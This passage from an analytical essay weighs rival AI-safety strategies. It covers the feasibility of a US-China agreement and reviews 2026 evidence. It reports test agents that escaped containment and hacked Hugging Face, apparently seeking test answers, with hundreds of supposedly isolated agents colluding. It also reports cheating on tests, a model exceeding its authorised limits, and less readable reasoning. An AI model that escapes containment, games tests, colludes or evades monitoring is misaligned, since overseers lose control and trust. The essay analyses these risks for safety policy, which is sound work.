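This makes it hard to say whether the plan allows enough time. Trade and diplomacy could improve in five years without anyone learning how to control a recursion. The paper proposes measuring the share of computing power that a project spends on improving its safeguards and the risk of human extinction that it is willing to accept, but neither measure would show whether the safeguards worked.

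### The attack on Hugging Face

All three works predate the summer of 2026, when several events showed outsiders more about how well AI companies control their systems. The most serious happened in July, when OpenAI was testing its most advanced models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours two weeks later, said that Hugging Face had detected the attack and notified OpenAI.

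Rodriguez said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR investigated and concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The incident is only limited evidence about alignment. The company had asked these agents to hack, so they were already looking for weaknesses in computer systems. Nobody can be certain what they were trying to achieve. They pursued a narrow, short-term aim and showed no sign of seeking power or intending to harm people.

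Kokotajlo thinks none of the components of the July incident was new. AIs had cheated on tests before and taken steps to hide it, and they had broken out of test environments when asked to. In July they combined these behaviors, without permission, and succeeded. He expects later failures to be more ambitious, because companies currently train AI on tasks that last a day or less but will move on to longer-term goals such as a year's profits. Aschenbrenner recommended delaying that kind of training as long as possible, because he thought it especially likely to produce dangerous long-term goals.

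Someone with Aschenbrenner's views could reply that trial and error worked, because companies can learn from any failure they detect and survive. Aschenbrenner feared that in a fast intelligence explosion the first notable failure might be a catastrophe, and the July incident wasn't one. But he also wanted sealed-off computers and AI monitors as a second line of defence in case alignment failed. In July the containment failed, and agents that were supposed to work separately helped each other. People who think the risk is low should therefore raise their estimate, especially if it relies on containment.

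How far it should rise depends on how surprising the attack would be if alignment were easy. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that alignment needs many years, and thinks such an attack is twice as likely in that case as it would be if a few months were enough. Their 10% should rise to

(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90) ≈ 18%.

The attack should change Kokotajlo's views less, because he had already seen each component and taken it into account. But Plan A also relies on AIs monitoring one another, so the attack raises the question of whether those AIs would cooperate against people. Developers would have trained them independently, which might make this less likely, but that isn't guaranteed.

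The incident also fits a distinction that Hendrycks and colleagues drew in 2025. They thought that developers could control individual AI systems reasonably well, but that a large population of AIs might cause problems that no single AI would.

### Other evidence from 2026

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Rodriguez had asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't simply learn from each incident and carry on. OpenAI still had a model that overstepped its limits two months after the attack, which is weak evidence that such problems take longer than a month or two to fix.

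But the tests did find the problem, and OpenAI gave up a product launch because of it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that no AI company had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety, and OpenAI's decision is encouraging on that point. It shouldn't much change either a low or a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe, though.

Reports that the reasoning of newer models has become harder to monitor give Aschenbrenner more reason to change his mind than they give Kokotajlo, who already assumes that people can't really see what these systems are thinking. Aschenbrenner thought AI would almost certainly stop reasoning in readable English by the end of an intelligence explosion, because there must be more efficient ways to think. But he hoped that the first automated researchers would still think out loud, so that people could catch them if they were scheming. If models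 become unreadable before those researchers arrive, his plan loses one of its best tools at the stage when it was supposed to be most useful. This should raise any low estimate of the risk of catastrophe that depended on readable reasoning.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on AIs being able to do useful alignment research. The most encouraging evidence for it is an August 2026 study in which Anthropic had automated researchers work on ten failures in AI models, and they mitigated all ten. Someone who thought catastrophe was likely and doubted that AIs could do such research has reason to lower their estimate of its probability a little.

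The result is less informative about Kokotajlo's main worry, failures that nobody knows about, because the researchers were working on failures that somebody had already chosen as targets. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Kokotajlo already expects AIs to do most of the research once people can trust them, so a success of this kind is roughly what he would have predicted.

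AI developers have also rated the risk of misalignment from their own models as low. These ratings are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe because they concern current models, which Kokotajlo also considers too limited to cause one, and because the developers have a commercial interest in low ratings.

None of the authors seems to have said publicly that these events changed his p(doom). When Kokotajlo discussed the Hugging Face attack, he treated it as an example of what he had been warning about and didn't give a new figure. This is reasonable if he expected something of the kind. Hearing from Aschenbrenner would be more informative, because his plan relied on several of the defences that have since come under strain.

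### What would show who is right

Ordinary safety tests can't settle the disagreement. A model that passes all of them may be aligned or may be hiding something, and Kokotajlo argues that people couldn't tell which. Settling it would require tests in which somebody already knows the right answer.

One way to create such tests is to plant hidden flaws in models. Aschenbrenner suggests checking whether safety training removes a planted flaw, and notes that some survived in early experiments. A harder version would have automated researchers examine many models without being told which had flaws or what kind. If they found nearly all the flaws, even in models more capable than themselves, Kokotajlo would have much less reason to insist on years. If they did worse as the models became more capable, a short lead would look inadequate. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that training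 produces by accident, so success would be weaker evidence than failure.

Evidence about whether repairs last would also help. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on methods that work on one generation of AI carrying over to the next with modest changes. If companies fix a problem and it stays fixed in the next few models, that is good evidence for his plan. If the problem comes back every time they change the design, developers should expect the repeated restarts that Kokotajlo describes. Companies could replace some of the guesses in the calculations above by publishing how long each repair took and how long they spent confirming that it had worked.

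Finally, researchers could measure how much human checking automated alignment research needs. They could give AIs problems with unpublished solutions, then ask experts to judge the answers without seeing those solutions. If the experts spotted wrong answers reliably and quickly, people could safely hand over a large share of the work to AIs. If they often approved convincing mistakes, f would be lower than it looked, and developers would need more time however fast their AIs worked.

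## Whether rival states would keep an agreement to slow down

A government that slows down to give alignment researchers more time also gives its rivals time to catch up. None of the three projects expects the US and China to trust each other, but they disagree about how a distrustful government would behave. Aschenbrenner expects it to cheat on any early treaty, so he thinks only a large American lead can provide time for safety work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect governments to break a moratorium, but think the threat of sabotage would restrain them. *AI 2040* says the US and China might keep a deal if each could check that the other was complying. It describes such a deal as unlikely but worth preparing for.

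A simple calculation helps to separate these views. Suppose a government would gain G by cheating successfully and lose P if its rival caught it, and the chance of getting caught is c. Cheating is a bad bet when

c × P > (1 − c) × G,

which means that c has to be greater than G / (G + P). If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of getting caught is enough. If the gain is 20 times the penalty, inspectors have to catch more than 95% of cheaters.

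Aschenbrenner thinks a few months of cheating could win a country everything, so G is enormous and no realistic inspection would be good enough. MAIM tries to raise P. Plan A tries to raise both c and P, and also to lower G by leaving a cheater with so few chips that a secret project would need more than a decade to succeed. Alexander calls the result a "trustless" deal in *Introducing Plan A*, meaning one worth signing even if the other side will cheat as much as it can. Aschenbrenner's cheater can win in months only with a large share of its country's chips, so his disagreement with *AI 2040* is partly about how many chips a government could hide.

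### Sabotage with and without an agreement

Both MAIM and Plan A rely on threats to the computing power that AI development needs. Plan A uses these threats to enforce an agreement, while MAIM does not require one.

| | MAIM | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any project that might let a rival dominate | Data centres built after the deal |
| How a government learns of a danger | Spies and satellites | Declared chips, inspectors and published research logs |
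| Means | Tampering and hacking, with missiles as a late resort | Withholding a code the chips need, or seizing data centres abroad |
| Likely cost to the attacker | Retaliation of an unknown kind | Its own new data centres |

Davidson objected that, under Plan A, a government might let a cheater go unpunished to save its own data centres. This is less of a problem for MAIM, because a government can start by spoiling one training run. That does much less damage than wrecking both countries' economies, and the victim might not know who did it.

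MAIM's greater weakness is that a government could learn of a rival's progress too late. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he prefers continuous publication to monthly visits by auditors, partly because a company could do a lot between visits. Spying has the same problem. If automated research is ten times as fast as today's, a government that learns of it two months late has missed 20 months of progress at today's pace. Satellites can show a new data centre being built, but not a company starting automated research in one that has served customers for years. MAIM therefore depends on spies inside the companies, and Aschenbrenner's security plan would shut them out.

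Both kinds of threat also work badly against dangers that are hard to judge. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a Chinese company researching AI that keeps learning on the job, which might make AI much more capable but also break the methods that had kept it aligned. Under Plan A, everyone would see the research in the published logs. If China's regulator allowed it, the US could argue, impose tariffs or even exclude China from the next Olympics. Kokotajlo accepts that the US probably wouldn't destroy all the new data centres over such research. He hopes that more frightening projects would be less likely to go ahead.

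Under MAIM, the US would probably learn about the same research from an intelligence report. The US could then sabotage the project quietly, which Plan A doesn't provide for, but it would know less about whether it needed to. Hendrycks and colleagues want advance warnings about escalation, which would make sabotage less likely to start a war, but a warning that China could rely on would already be a limited kind of agreement.

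A treaty can also be backed by force. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt that could last for decades. Governments would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that tried to build superintelligence, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Such a treaty has an advantage over MAIM because governments would decide beforehand what counts as a violation and would have inspectors to look for one.

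### Whether inspectors could find the chips

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. The upper limit is strict, since by their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored building. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

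These limits fit together fairly well. An H100 running at half its top speed does roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so 16 of them would need

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years, to reach the banned size.

Governments would look for larger collections of chips by combining sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and spying. The biggest sites are easy to find, but it is hard to show that nobody has kept back a few thousand chips.

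Smuggling makes this harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. With 1% of the central estimate, or 6,600 chips, a developer could finish a training run of the banned size in about two days. Because the range is so wide, inspectors who found 600,000 chips couldn't tell whether they had nearly all of them or well under half.

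Kokotajlo worries that even the Chinese government may not know where all the AI chips in China are. He told 80,000 Hours that this could ruin a deal both countries wanted, because China couldn't prove that it had no secret project and the US wouldn't take its word. For such a deal, it matters more that China can find its own chips than that the US can. He would either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them, because controls that smugglers can evade create a hidden stock of chips.

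*AI 2040* assumes that inspectors would miss 1.5% of all chips, and the estimated number of smuggled chips doesn't clearly contradict this. The Hudson Institute reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that puts American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a newer Nvidia chip. If a B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, the smuggled chips equal about 4% of that year's production. By the time of the 2029 deal, they would be a much smaller share of the world's total, and China could declare many of them. But the smuggling estimate ends in 2025, and more chips may have been smuggled since.

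Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. This is right for a long halt, because a secret project of any useful size gets closer to superintelligence every year while the open projects stand still. The share matters more under Plan A, where the open projects keep advancing and only have to stay ahead of a secret one.

Better algorithms make a halt harder still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Since

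3^2.5 ≈ 16,

one chip could do in two and a half years what takes 16 today, and the limit on private ownership would soon have to fall below a single chip. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress by itself.

They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check the training runs that were still legal for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done banned research. These measures are sensible, but they would be much less reliable than counting chips, because a researcher can work out an algorithm without a power station and a government could hide a small team more easily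 than a data centre.

So the technical evidence supports a deal lasting about a decade better than one lasting several decades. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that a safety treaty is "fanciful", at least where cheating would require a large data centre. But Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. The equipment also has no track record against a government determined to evade it.

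Inspections can't stop a government from openly leaving the deal. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that left could develop AI quickly if it still had its data centres. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might force the country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but Scher and colleagues rejected this option because people would lose the use of existing AI.

### How large the American lead is

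Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If so, the six-month halt that Aschenbrenner thinks may be necessary would use up the entire American lead, which he hoped would be two years.

The US is much further ahead in chips. According to the Hudson Institute, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of the Chinese company Huawei, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the US in 2026. Using the conversion above, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 have roughly two to four times the computing power of Huawei's expected 2026 production.

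Anthropic says China has progressed despite this gap because of talented researchers, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and would gain from tighter controls, so its account deserves some caution. If it is correct, Aschenbrenner could reasonably say that the US lead is short because the US hasn't followed his advice. Better security and enforcement might lengthen the lead, but China would still have its talented researchers.

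The chip gap could also matter more during an intelligence explosion, which would depend on computing power. The US might then pull ahead of China even if the two countries' models were nearly equal at the start, unless China stole the finished American model.

The six-month estimate also doesn't show that China would be ahead after a year's pause. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can copy what has already worked. If Kokotajlo is right that much Chinese progress comes from American work, Chinese companies would slow down once they reached the frontier and had nobody to copy. A short pause would then be less dangerous than the size of the lead suggests. Much depends on how fast China could advance by itself, which is unknown because it has not yet been in the lead.

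### Whether either government wants a deal

A country that thinks it is winning has less reason to agree to slow down. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think they will win in the long run. As long as they believe both, he doesn't expect them to want a deal. They might change their minds after more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they realised superintelligence was only a few years away and they had too few chips to get there first. He tentatively thinks the US is less likely than China to agree, because it is ahead.

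Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this leaves very little to agree on. Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse a deal for those same reasons. A deal that kept the US far ahead would look to China like a way of holding it back. Inspections don't solve this, because the two governments disagree about how much power each should end up with. Kokotajlo replies that negotiators could adjust the terms, for instance by guaranteeing the US a larger advantage in chips, but that helps only if some set of terms would satisfy both governments.

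Whether one exists depends partly on how dangerous the governments think AI is. Suppose each values a tie at half as much as a victory, and values defeat and catastrophe at nothing. The US thinks it would win 70% of the races that don't end in catastrophe, and China thinks it would win 50%. (The two add up to more than 100% because rivals are often both optimistic.) If both put the risk at 5% in a race and 2% under a deal, the race is worth more to the US:

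- Race: 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67
- Deal: 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49

China values the race at 0.48, so it would just about accept the deal. If the risk is instead 50% with the race and 15% with the deal, the race is worth 0.35 to the US and the deal 0.43, so both countries should sign. Friedman is right that a shared danger doesn't settle who gets what, but both governments will care less about that if the danger is large enough.

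Official talks have not got nearly this far. The first US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. The US brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought diplomats who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported. This shows both governments will discuss the subject at a high level, and a channel might stop an accident from turning into a crisis. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what the two countries can build or lets anyone inspect a data centre. A day later Trump said that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. His remark is good evidence against a binding deal while he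 is president, but weaker evidence against Plan A, in which the president elected in 2028 makes the deal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and for governments to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing. Support from the companies that would have to slow down removes one obstacle to a deal. But Amodei committed Anthropic to carrying out only one of his proposals on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. That wouldn't slow down a Chinese competitor, and it might not slow down Anthropic either.

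Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency and other steps that build confidence. The new dialogue could be one such step. Kokotajlo thinks people in Washington are good at judging what is possible now and bad at judging what will be possible in a few years. He told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration had gone from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering Anthropic to stop deploying one of its models, because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. This shows that a government can change course quickly, but restricting an American company is much easier than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

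His favourite precedent is the Second World War. The US and the Soviet Union were close to being enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, after which they coordinated constantly, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. He imagines Plan A working the same way, with hundreds of officials in continual contact rather than a treaty that both countries sign and file away. The comparison supports his view that enemies can cooperate without trust. But the two countries had a common enemy that was already attacking, whereas Plan A has to work before the AI attacks anyone. Their alliance also ended soon after Germany's defeat.

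A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China. If a president came to see superintelligence as a weapon, the reader expected the government to take over the AI companies, which would be simpler and probably more popular than a treaty. In that case, fear of AI could lead to something like Aschenbrenner's project instead of Plan A.

States might keep cheating even after signing a deal. In three or four of the AI Futures Project's war games, the US and China shut down most of their data centres after an AI escaped, and one or both then ran a secret project with smuggled chips. The games show only how people expect governments to behave. They fit Plan A's assumption that governments will cheat, but the players ran out of time before finding out whether the secret projects would succeed.

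A deal could also come under strain without any cheating. Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* that if AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the US would pull ahead by a factor of

(2.5 / 2)^10 ≈ 9

in a decade. China might then abandon a deal that both countries had kept perfectly. *AI 2040* has them limit AI-driven growth to zones that everyone can monitor, so the agreement would have to cover much of the economy as well as AI research.

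### How bad it would be if the rival won

None of the authors has quantified the harm a rival's victory would do, but they clearly disagree about it. Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship and trusts American institutions to prevent one, so he thinks it matters enormously which country wins.

Kokotajlo is also afraid of an American victory. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants the US to win because it is a democracy should worry about whether it would stay one. A president and a chief executive might fight over who commands the superintelligent AIs, and the winner could become a dictator. Even if American democracy survived, he thinks people in other countries should be terrified, because American companies could take all their jobs and the American military could easily defeat theirs. He therefore sees less to gain from racing to prevent a Chinese victory, though that doesn't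 mean he would be indifferent to one.

Superintelligence Strategy considers what the losing country would do. It argues against an American monopoly because China would sabotage it, even if American control were good for the world. The more a government fears losing, the more believable its threat of sabotage is, which helps the paper's strategy. But the same fear makes a treaty harder to sign, because every concession looks dangerous. Someone who thinks both governments are terrified of losing therefore has a reason to prefer MAIM to Plan A, however likely they think catastrophe is.

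Differences of this kind can outweigh a large difference in p(doom). In the rule for choosing between racing and slowing down, w was the harm of a rival's dominance as a fraction of the harm of catastrophe. If the US would otherwise have dominated the world, the loss is only w − v, where v is the harm of American dominance on the same scale. Suppose two people both set w at 0.8 and think that trying to slow down has a 20% chance of working and adds a 10% chance that China ends up dominating the world instead of the US.

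The first person puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% in a race and 10% under a slowdown that holds, and trusts the US, so v is 0.1. Trying to slow down gains 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and loses 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so this person should race. The second person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% in a race and 5% under a slowdown that holds, but fears an American dictatorship, so v is 0.6. Trying to slow down gains 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 and loses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so this person should try to slow down, despite thinking catastrophe is half as likely as the first person does.
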